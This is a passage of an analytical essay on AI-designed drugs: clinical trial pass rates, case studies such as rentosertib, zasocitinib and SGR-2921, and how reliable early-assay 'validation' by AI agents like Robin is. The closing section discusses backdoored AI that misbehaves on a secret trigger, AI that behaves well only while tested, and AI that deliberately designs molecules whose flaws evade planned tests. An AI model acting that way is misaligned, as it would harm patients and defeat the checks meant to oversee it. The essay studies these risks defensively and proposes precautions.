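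Whether IQVIA had enough data to detect such a rise in failures depends partly on how large the rise would be. Suppose 1,000 ordinary candidates enter Phase I, 473 pass, and 132 of those pass Phase II. Suppose an AI company's 1,000 candidates are no better, but it advances 750 of them to Phase II. If the extra 277 all fail there, the Phase II pass rate falls from 28% to about 18% (132 of 750).

By the sample-size formula used earlier for rare harms, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 260 Phase II results in each group. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a 2026 conference analysis that counted only 117 AI-enabled candidates that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase I. With so few results, the "on par" finding is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out that part of the Phase I advantage comes from lenient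 decisions.

### What a higher Phase I pass rate is worth

Suppose the 75% is right and AI candidates do as well as the rest of the industry after Phase I. Of 1,000 candidates entering human trials:

| | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Approved | Share of Phase I passes that later fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, 2014–2023 | 473 | 132 | 67 | 86% |
| With a 75% Phase I pass rate | 750 | 210 | 106 | 86% |

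The likelihood of approval rises from 6.7% to 10.6%, which would mean over 50% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. But it would also mean that an AI-designed drug that has passed Phase I is no more likely to reach the market than any other drug that has passed Phase I.

The Phase II pass rate matters more and is much less certain. Its interval from the 2024 count is 12% to 74%. Assuming a 75% pass rate in Phase I and the industry's rates after Phase II, that interval gives a likelihood of approval from 5% to 28%.

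*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the pattern to what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, whereas Phase II also tests the theory that acting on the target will help patients. Machine learning can learn what makes a molecule well behaved from many past examples, but there are far fewer examples of targets that turned out to matter in people.

This is plausible, and it fits the AstraZeneca review, which found that many efficacy failures involved poorly supported targets. But the pass rates alone don't establish it, because one count includes ten Phase II results and the number in the other is unstated. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a 2026 *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper similarly described AI's clinical impact as "disappointingly limited".

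### Drugs that did not help patients

The London company BenevolentAI developed BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. The company's software, which searches biomedical data for links between proteins and diseases, helped it choose the target, a family of receptors involved in itch and inflammation. The ointment passed its preclinical tests and proved safe enough for a Phase IIa trial in patients. In April 2023, BenevolentAI announced that the drug had missed its efficacy endpoints. The company then cut 180 jobs and $56 million in costs, according to IntuitionLabs.

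None of the safety checks could have shown BenevolentAI that its ointment would not work. A completely inert ointment would pass a toxicity study and a Phase I trial nearly every time, so a company that made only harmless, ineffective drugs would also have a high Phase I pass rate. Phase I results are therefore weak evidence that AI has found useful drugs.

REC-994 came from Recursion, an American company that photographs human cells under a microscope and trains software to recognise how disease changes their appearance. The company tests thousands of compounds on diseased cells and looks for those that make the cells look healthy again. REC-994 was an existing compound that came out of this kind of screen. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can cause seizures and strokes. It isn't AI-designed by the strict definition,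 because AI was used only to find a disease it might treat.

The drug passed Phase I and seemed safe in a year-long Phase II trial with 62 patients. Brain scans suggested that lesions had shrunk in patients on the higher dose. But this apparent benefit did not persist, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025, according to ProMarket.

An early signal like this is often due to chance. Suppose a trial compares two doses with a placebo on five measures of benefit, and the drug does nothing. If the ten comparisons are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, there is a 22% chance of at least one false positive. Following the same patients for longer is a fairly cheap way to check, and in this case it saved Recursion from paying for a larger trial.

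Sources differ on why REC-994 was dropped. Fortune presents it as one of three drugs that Recursion shelved to cut costs after merging with Exscientia, whereas *AI in Drug Discovery* cites limited efficacy. Both can be true, since a company short of money will drop its least convincing drugs first. The case shows how hard it can be to separate commercial failures from biological ones in the industry's statistics.

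VRG50635 was a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Verge Genomics used machine learning on data from human tissue to choose the target, an enzyme called PIKfyve. The drug did not advance beyond an early trial in patients, according to the trade site PharmaVoice.

Starting from human tissue should avoid some of the problems with animal models, which misled the developers of NXY-059. But tissue from people who already have a disease can't easily show whether an unusual protein level caused the damage or resulted from it. Torcetrapib's developers faced the same problem with HDL cholesterol. A larger dataset would help an algorithm find more of these associations but wouldn't show which are causes.

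Exscientia dropped another drug, which blocked the A2A receptor to help the immune system attack tumours, after a competitor's data suggested that the drug would have limited effect. The competitor's trial was also a test of Exscientia's drug, because a better-designed molecule won't help patients much if blocking the receptor doesn't.

Recursion has a more promising result with REC-4881, a drug it licensed from Takeda after AI suggested a new use. The drug is for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of precancerous polyps in the bowel. In a Phase Ib/II trial, patients' polyp burden fell by a median of 43% over three months, and most patients still had a reduction 12 weeks after stopping the drug.

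A fall this large is unlikely to happen without treatment. But polyp burden is a surrogate endpoint, and everyone in the trial gets the drug, so there is no placebo group to show how much polyp burden would have varied without it. The trial is due to finish in 2027.

### Two deaths in the SGR-2921 trial

People could apparently tolerate the failed drugs above, but SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug from the American software company Schrödinger, failed on safety. The company stopped developing it in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in a Phase I trial, according to IntuitionLabs.

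Schrödinger's software uses physics to calculate how strongly a molecule should bind to a protein, and machine learning to extend those calculations to far more molecules than physics alone could handle. This helps chemists find a molecule that binds tightly to its target but not to similar proteins. It can't guarantee that blocking the target is safe, or predict every other effect the molecule will have in a very sick patient.

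It's difficult to tell how much the drug contributed to the deaths, because people with advanced leukaemia often die during trials and this small Phase I trial had no control group. But Schrödinger took the deaths seriously enough to stop, and Phase I served its purpose of identifying possible safety problems.

The case is evidence against ProMarket's claim that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of making the right molecule, but one drug can't show that computational design makes molecules more dangerous. In the 2024 count, three of 24 compounds did not succeed in Phase I, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the failure rate was 32%.

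### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of what AI can do in drug discovery, because AI contributed both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs. Insilico's software linked the disease to a protein called TNIK, and a generative model, which proposes new chemical structures, then helped create a molecule that blocks TNIK.

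*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. The trial mainly tested safety, and about as many patients had side effects on the drug as on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

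Researchers also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. According to the trial's report in *Nature Medicine*, FVC changed as follows:

| Group | Average change in FVC over 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The difference is about 119 ml, which would be an excellent result if it were accurate. Lung capacity normally falls in this disease, so even holding it steady would help.

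But the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +250 ml for the difference, so the trial can't quite rule out that the drug had no benefit. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three schedules, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect.

The response to rentosertib increased with the dose, which is weak further evidence that the drug works. If it had no effect, the three dosing schedules would still fall in that order by chance one time in six.

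Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial, GENESIS-IPF-3. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Neither patients nor doctors will know who is getting the drug. The main endpoint is the annual rate of decline in FVC, and an important secondary endpoint is the time until a patient's disease first progresses.

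This trial should be a much better test of the drug. If half the patients get the placebo and FVC varies from patient to patient about as much as it did in Phase IIa, the trial will have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 56 ml, less than half the Phase IIa result. FVC will probably vary more over a year, which would raise that threshold, but the trial could still detect a benefit well below the Phase IIa result.

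A year of treatment also gives slow harms more time to appear. Twelve weeks is a short test for a drug that patients may take for the rest of their lives, and fialuridine's toxicity became obvious only after about that long. But 320 patients are too few to find rare harms. If 160 take rentosertib and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be nearly one in 50, by the rule of three.

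On average across the industry, a drug entering Phase III has about a 50% chance of approval. Rentosertib's chance may be lower, because its Phase II evidence is limited and no approved drug has shown that blocking TNIK helps patients. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Insilico also has garutadustat, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, in Phase II in China.

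### Zasocitinib

The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals inside immune cells. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics developed the drug with Schrödinger's software, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion.

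Takeda (2026) reports results from two Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries. Patients took zasocitinib, a placebo or apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. After 16 weeks, the results were:

| Outcome | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4% and 69.2% | 32.1% and 29.7% | 10.7% and 12.6% |
| At least 90% improvement | 61.3% and 51.9% | 16.8% and 15.9% | 5.0% and 4.0% |
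| Complete (100%) improvement | 33.4% and 25.2% | 2.9% and 4.3% | 0.7% and 1.1% |

(Each pair gives the smaller trial first.) The effects were very large and appeared in both trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The trials also measured something patients care about directly, which avoids the problem torcetrapib had with its surrogate endpoint.

Takeda then compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved TYK2 blocker that Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu. The trial included 606 adults, according to PharmaShots' *Takeda Reports P-III (LATITUDE Atlas) Trial Data on Zasocitinib for Plaque Psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. That is one more patient with clear skin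 for every four to five treated with zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib. Zasocitinib also did better on every secondary goal, according to Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*.

Stein Gold, the dermatologist who led the comparison, attributes the gap to differences between the molecules. Zasocitinib is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 over the related JAK enzymes, compared with about 87 times for deucravacitinib. It also blocks an important inflammatory signal for 24 hours, compared with just under five for deucravacitinib.

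The longer blockade seems to explain the clearer skin more directly than selectivity does, because selectivity mainly helps avoid side effects. Selectivity may still have helped indirectly by letting Takeda use a dose high enough to block TYK2 all day. If so, laboratory measurements identified a property that mattered to patients.

The safety results are a little less reassuring. In the two larger trials, 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib had a serious adverse event within 16 weeks, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and less than 1% on placebo. Takeda says it identified no new safety signals, and the drug did not necessarily cause these events, but regulators will presumably want to know what they were. The most common side effects were acne, colds and other respiratory infections.

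These trials lasted 52 and 60 weeks, but people with psoriasis may take a pill for decades. Rofecoxib was on sale for years before its risk became clear, so zasocitinib's long-term safety would still be uncertain after approval.

The FDA has given the application a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The European Medicines Agency is reviewing it too.

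### Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed

People who track the field disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug. The blog Live in the Future calls it the furthest-advanced AI-assisted compound, while IntuitionLabs ranks rentosertib first. If zasocitinib counts, an AI-designed drug has already clearly succeeded in Phase III, and the first approval could come within months. If it doesn't, no AI-designed drug has yet finished Phase III, and rentosertib is the leading candidate.

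The drug arguably belongs here because chemists relied heavily on software to choose which molecules to make, and that software used machine learning. But much of the selection depended on physics-based calculations. Programs that calculate the forces between atoms don't have to learn from data what a good drug looks like, and drug companies were using them long before the current interest in AI. Takeda didn't credit AI or machine learning in its announcement of the Phase III results.

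By the strict definition, zasocitinib counts as AI-designed only if machine learning did most of the choosing, which is doubtful, so "computationally designed" is a more accurate label. Insilico's claim to the first Phase III trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug avoids this dispute because nobody says a generative model produced zasocitinib.

Any rule for counting drugs as AI-designed should apply equally to successes and failures. Zasocitinib and SGR-2921 came from the same company's software, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should count the two deaths in the SGR-2921 trial against AI. Leaving out both drugs would also be fair. With so few drugs, one inconsistent decision can noticeably change the pass rate. Four of ten drugs passed Phase II, and adding one success would raise the rate from 40% to 45%, while removing one would lower it to 33%.

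The FDA can't settle the matter, because its approval records don't classify drugs by whether AI helped discover them. Deciding which drugs count as AI-designed will probably get harder as more companies use AI somewhere in their work. Merck and Moderna, for example, use it to choose which features of each patient's tumour their experimental melanoma vaccine should target. The vaccine has succeeded in Phase III, but Primack and Rychlewski treat this use of AI as a way of making decisions for individual patients rather than as wholesale drug development.

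For judging AI, its contribution to a drug matters more than whether the drug is labeled AI-designed. Trials of deucravacitinib, which the FDA approved in 2022, had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Zasocitinib's developers therefore had to find a better molecule for a proven target, which is valuable but avoids the most common reason for failure in Phase II. Rentosertib's trials also have to show that its target matters. Success in Phase III would be better evidence that AI can find new treatments than approval of zasocitinib would be, although it would still be evidence from only one drug.

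## AI-designed molecules supported only by early assays

Researchers have tested zasocitinib and rentosertib in patients, but most molecules that AI systems design or propose are supported only by a laboratory result, often from cells in a dish. Their developers often call them "validated" anyway. The reliability of such validation matters for AI safety as well as for medicine, because one argument for letting powerful AI systems do science is that people can check the results by experiment.

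### Checking the design instead of trusting the designer

An AI system that can act by itself may do harm before anyone notices. A system that only outputs molecule designs seems much safer, because people can test a molecule before any patient takes it, so they don't need to trust the system as much.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops a strict version of this idea. An AI's output would take effect only after a verifier showed that it met a written safety specification. The verifier would rely on a world model, a mathematical description of how the output would affect the world. If the output passed, it wouldn't matter how the AI was built or whether anyone understood its inner workings.

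But the check they have in mind is a proof, or at least a mathematical limit on the probability of harm. They argue that experimental tests alone are not enough.

One of their examples is an AI that translates a program from C into Rust. A proof that both versions always give the same output covers every permitted input, whereas running both on 10,000 inputs covers only those 10,000. But the proof covers only what the specification states, and only if the world model is right. Even a perfect translation will reproduce any mistake in the original program.

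Nobody can write a proof like this for a drug, because it would need an accurate model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to observe. So drug developers rely on experiments, each of which tests certain doses in certain cells, animals or people for a certain time.

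A long run of successful tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is three per million. They add that such a conclusion may fail if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Conditions change far more than that when a molecule moves from a dish of cells to a patient.

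An AI that only proposes molecules is safer than one that can give them to people, because its molecules can be checked first. How much safer depends on how many flawed molecules the checks miss and on who does the checking.

### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a group of AI agents that search the scientific literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

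A layer of support cells behind the retina engulfs and digests the debris shed by the eye's light-sensing cells, but does this less well in people with the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers, compared ten possible disease mechanisms and recommended looking for drugs that make the support cells engulf more. It then proposed 30 existing drugs, and the researchers tested the five ranked highest, including Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In a second round they tested ten more drugs, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker. AI chose only the new use for ripasudil, which Japan had already approved for glaucoma.

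The researchers gave the drug to support cells in a dish for an hour, then added tiny beads for three hours. The beads glow in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it engulfs, so a brighter cell has engulfed more. Control cells got only DMSO, a common solvent. The researchers used beads because they were available, although Robin had suggested fragments of light-sensing cells, which the support cells clear away in the eye.

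Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, or by 650%. A human analysis also found an increase, but only 1.75-fold, or 75%.

Such a gap can arise because an analyst has to decide which cells to count. Suppose 2% of control cells and 15% of treated cells glow very brightly, while 40% of control cells and 70% of treated cells glow at least a little. Counting only the very bright cells gives a 7.5-fold increase, while counting all the glowing cells gives a 1.75-fold increase. Robin can reduce random variation by repeating an analysis ten times and looking for a consensus, but ten runs of the same software may well share a bias.

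This is a problem for the safety argument because Robin recommended the assay, proposed the drug and analysed the data. If nobody had repeated the analysis, Robin would have done much of the checking of its own proposal.

Ghareeb and colleagues write that Robin "identified and validated" ripasudil as a candidate, and even that they identified "a novel treatment". The experiment can't support the second claim. It lasted about four hours, but the disease develops over years. Nobody yet knows whether making these cells engulf more debris would save anyone's sight, and the cells might not digest the debris any faster.

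The positive result was also fairly predictable. Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps these cells engulf more, and ripasudil blocks the same enzyme. Choosing a drug with support in the literature was sensible, but it meant the experiment mostly confirmed what was already likely.

The next steps would be to repeat the experiment with real debris and several doses, then test the drug in animals with retinal disease. Glaucoma drops act mainly at the front of the eye, so a developer would also have to show that enough ripasudil reaches the back. Trials long enough to measure changes in patients' vision would follow. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers say such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

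### Co-Scientist and an antimicrobial peptide

On the same day, *Nature* published a paper on Google's Co-Scientist, another group of AI agents that proposes research ideas. In one test, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts picked five from the 30 highest-ranked proposals, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells in a dish.

Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish would also kill the patient, so it is encouraging that some of the drugs worked at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use. But these tests don't show whether the AI helped to find the drugs. The natural control would be to test five drugs that leukaemia specialists had picked without Co-Scientist. If three of those also killed the cells, the AI would have saved the specialists some reading but not improved their choices.

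Co-Scientist's work on liver fibrosis used a better assay. Fibrosis is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, which kills more than 1.4 million people a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Experts chose three of the 15 highest-ranked proposals for testing, and two of the treatments significantly reduced fibrosis without obvious toxicity. These were also repurposed drugs.

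*AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* describes the test system, human liver organoids, which are small clusters of several types of liver cell grown in tiny wells. Researchers used image analysis to track both scarring and toxicity in the same clusters over time. Using human cells avoids the species differences that made monkeys a poor test of TGN1412, and measuring toxicity alongside scarring can catch a drug that reduces scarring only by poisoning the cells.

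The same paper attributes the shortage of fibrosis treatments to poor animal and laboratory models. If that's right, a new model could be very valuable, but someone has to show that the organoids predict results in patients better than the old models. The obvious way is to test the organoids with drugs whose results in patients are already known, as Ewart and colleagues did with their liver chip. That's harder for fibrosis, because so few drugs have worked. The two proposals would still need evidence from whole animals or other systems, and then trials long enough to show that patients' livers improve.

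An example from early 2026 is closer to true AI design. Drug Target Review describes a group of papers on AI-designed molecules that researchers had "experimentally validated" in preclinical settings. The most striking is WP-CAMPER1, a chain of 12 amino acids that kills *Staphylococcus* bacteria and was designed with an AI platform called CAMPER.

Testing whether a molecule kills bacteria in a dish is unusually relevant for an antibiotic, because the drug has to kill the same kind of bacterium in the patient. But enzymes in the blood can break up a short chain of amino acids before it reaches the infection, and some chains that puncture bacteria also damage human cells. Before human trials begin, a developer therefore has to show that such a molecule survives in the body, cures infected animals at a dose that doesn't harm them, and can be made in quantity.

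### From a confirmed hit to an approved drug

A confirmed hit is a molecule that has shown the desired effect in an assay and done so again when researchers repeated the test. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul, Mytelka and colleagues estimated pass rates for the steps between a hit and the first human trial, using industry benchmarks and data from Eli Lilly, where they worked. Combining their rates with Chancellor's 6.7% likelihood of approval from Phase I gives:

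| Step | Pass rate | Share of hits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hit to lead (finding a molecule worth improving) | 75% | 75% |
| Lead optimisation (improving it) | 85% | 64% |
| Preclinical tests | 69% | 44% |
| Phase I to approval | 6.7% | 2.9% |

So a confirmed hit has roughly a 3% chance of leading to an approved drug. With Paul and colleagues' own, more optimistic success rates for the human trials, the chance would be about 5%.

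These rates apply to projects. Chemists usually replace the original hit with an improved version during a project, so the exact molecule in an announcement has a lower chance of reaching the market. The rates also come from companies that had already decided to fund the work, whereas a university laboratory that announces a hit may have nobody willing to pay for the next step. Researchers are also more likely to announce their best results than their average ones.

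For AI-designed molecules, 3% could be too low, since good software may avoid many of the problems that chemists normally have to fix. But even if every hit made it through all three steps before human trials, the chance of approval would be only 6.7%. If AI-designed molecules also passed Phase I 75% of the time, as in IQVIA's count, the chance would be 10.6%.

A repurposed drug has better odds in some ways. People have already taken ripasudil, so a developer might be able to skip most of the early safety work. The industry's average chance of approval from the start of Phase II is about 14% (0.28 × 0.55 × 0.918). That is probably too high for ripasudil, because most candidates entering Phase II are supported by more evidence than a four-hour experiment in a dish. A company may also have little reason to pay for trials of an old drug that competitors can copy.

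For antibiotics, using Chancellor's 8.4% success rate from Phase I for infectious disease raises a hit's estimated chance of success to 3.7%. The relevance of the bacteria-killing test is a reason to raise the estimate further. But doctors try to hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, which limits sales, so companies may drop antibiotics that work.

A 3% chance of approval isn't negligible if hits cost little to find. Out of 100 independent hits, about three would lead to approved drugs, and the chance of getting at least one would be 95%. But finding those three would require human trials of 44 hits. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, most of it spent on trials and on the candidates that fail in them.

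### Better molecules and the Phase II bottleneck

In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), Andreas Bender, David Shaywitz, Jack Scannell and colleagues distinguish a ligand, a molecule that binds to a target, from a drug, which also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, do no serious harm and help the patient. Public databases list more than a million biologically active ligands, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs (Shaywitz, *AI in Drug R&D*, 2026). AI could multiply the number of ligands without adding many drugs.

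They also modelled where an improvement would help most, and found that it was in clinical success, especially around Phase II. The pass rates above give a similar answer. Suppose AI could halve the failures at one stage and change nothing else:

| Stage improved | Pass rate now | Pass rate with half the failures | Chance of approval from a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.9% |
| Hit to lead | 75% | 87.5% | 3.4% |
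| Lead optimisation | 85% | 92.5% | 3.2% |
| Preclinical tests | 69% | 84.5% | 3.6% |
| Phase I | 47.3% | 73.7% | 4.6% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 64.0% | 6.7% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 77.5% | 4.2% |

This comparison slightly favors Phase II, because halving the failures there means preventing 36 per 100 candidates, which is much harder than preventing 12 or 13 in the early stages. But the numbers differ because the early stages don't have many failures left to remove.

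Bender and colleagues say so much AI work goes into finding ligands because that is where the data are. A model can learn from thousands of cheap binding results, whereas a Phase II trial produces one result after a year or more. Shaywitz quotes a similar view from Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro. She thinks that AI has become good at making molecules for a given target, but that people often don't know which target to choose.

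A model can also score well on its data for the wrong reason. Bender and colleagues describe a method that searched for chemical features that distinguish bitter compounds from others. It ranked parts of sugar rings highest. Natural products are often bitter and often carry sugars, so sugar rings predicted bitterness well in that dataset but were not a sufficient explanation for it. A chemist can easily spot this mistake, but similar mistakes are much harder to spot in toxicity data.

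Shaywitz does not blame every Phase II failure on the target. A drug can also fail because too little of it reached the tissue, or because the trial was badly designed. Better molecules would help more of the drug reach the tissue, so AI chemistry might raise the Phase II pass rate somewhat even if nobody gets better at choosing targets.

The venture capitalist Bruce Booth expects the surplus of molecules to hurt the industry's return on investment for the next three to five years before things improve. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises the essay in which he made this argument, published in October. AI lets small teams design molecules that once took a large research department, but it works best near known targets and chemistry, so many programmes pursue the same targets. By Booth's count, each of the eight most popular targets has more than 100 programmes worldwide.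 He expects these programmes to compete for toxicity testing and trial patients.

Investors can lose money on a crowded target, but Booth concedes that patients may still benefit, because the best of many similar drugs is likely to be better than the first. Zasocitinib's results against deucravacitinib are a good example.

Crowding also makes the trial record harder to interpret. If most AI programmes aim at known targets, they should pass Phase II more often than other programmes, because the target, the biggest source of uncertainty, is better understood. IQVIA found about the same pass rate for both. Commercial decisions may explain part of the shortfall, because companies in a crowded field drop more drugs for business reasons, and those count as failures.

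Pearlman reaches a similar conclusion to Booth's, but from the biology rather than from investment. The BCG analysts saw the high Phase I pass rate in their 2024 count as a sign of progress, but Pearlman thinks Phase II is as much of an obstacle as it ever was. That is a reasonable reading of the data so far, although ten Phase II results are too few to establish it.

### Whether better drugs would shorten trials

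Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that trials are slow largely because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work, and that AI would help by producing better drugs as well as laboratory models and simulations that predict human results more accurately. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials might eventually take one year.

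Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for the outcome, however good the drug is.

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can imitate it well by removing a rat's ovaries, and results in these rats predict how people respond to drugs. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. In a Phase III trial, researchers have to wait for patients to break bones, so the trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

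Amodei has a point about effect size, though, because a sufficiently effective drug could make a one-year trial feasible. Suppose 5% of untreated patients break a bone over three years. By the sample-size formula used earlier for rare harms, a three-year trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to detect a reduction to 4%, but 400 in each group would be enough to detect a reduction to 1.5%. If fractures occur at a steady rate and the drug works immediately, a one-year trial of the more effective drug would need about 1,200 patients in each group.

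Safety testing is harder to speed up. If 6,700 people take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 2,200 for its true rate. With 1,200 people, the limit is one in 400. A one-year trial would also miss harms that take longer to appear. A better drug might have fewer side effects, but regulators would still need evidence of that.

Teslo also argues that trials produce knowledge beyond whether a particular drug works. For example, it took large trials of CETP blockers in patients to show that raising HDL does little for the heart. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from laboratory and animal data, so they need far more data from people before they can predict human results with near certainty. Those data come from trials, especially small early ones. Teslo therefore wants early trials to start faster, as in Australia,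 where an ethics committee can approve most of them and the regulator only has to be notified.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Teslo also expects AI to design better candidates, and Amodei's prediction depends on having much better models of human biology. If those models first need years of human data, trials can't get much shorter until those data exist. A surrogate endpoint can shorten trials, but someone has to prove that it predicts the real outcome. Qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which Teslo attributes mostly to scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. AI could help with the analysis, but companies would still have to agree to share their data.

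### Accidental and intended flaws

As far as anyone knows, the flaws in the industry's failed drugs were all accidents. The developers of TGN1412, which injured volunteers, and torcetrapib, which raised the death rate, wanted their drugs to work and would have been glad to find the flaws sooner. An accidental flaw has no connection to the tests a company plans to run, except that the easily detected flaws get removed first. This is why adding a different kind of test usually helps.

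Machine learning can weaken this protection even when no one has bad intent. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI system that searches millions of structures for the highest predicted assay score will tend to find molecules that score well because of errors in the prediction or the assay. The molecules' flaws are still accidental, but they are concentrated where the test is weakest. The false pass rate for such molecules could therefore be higher than estimates based on the historical record.

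An intended flaw would be worse. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could train an AI system to misbehave only when given a secret trigger, or that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. A molecule can't tell a trial from ordinary use, so the intent would have to come from the AI that designed it or from a person controlling that AI. Either could choose a molecule with a harm that the planned tests would not reveal.

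Testing could then increase the share of designs that have an intended flaw. Suppose that, of 100,000 designs entering Phase I, 100 have an intended flaw and pass every test. The other 99,900 pass at the ordinary rate of 6.7%, which leaves about 6,700. The share with an intended flaw rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, because the tests removed only designs without one.

The assumption that the flawed designs always pass requires a designer who can predict human results far better than AI has demonstrated in drug development. To pass Phase III, a molecule has to help patients, so the designer would have to predict both that benefit and the later harm. A designer who could do that could also make extremely good medicines, and the failure rates of today's AI drugs are decent evidence that no such designer exists yet.

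But this is reassuring only because today's systems are weak. The argument that people can rely on checking a design is meant for AI systems too capable to trust, and those systems would be best at predicting what the checks miss. We can't use the industry's pass rates to estimate how often such a system would succeed in exploiting those gaps, because the data include no attempts to do so.

Some precautions would help against both kinds of flaw. A developer can keep the designer from choosing the assay or analysing the results, use tests the designer has no information about, and have chemists modify the molecule independently. Modifying it might remove a carefully chosen flaw but could also add an accidental one, so the developer would have to repeat the tests on the new molecule.
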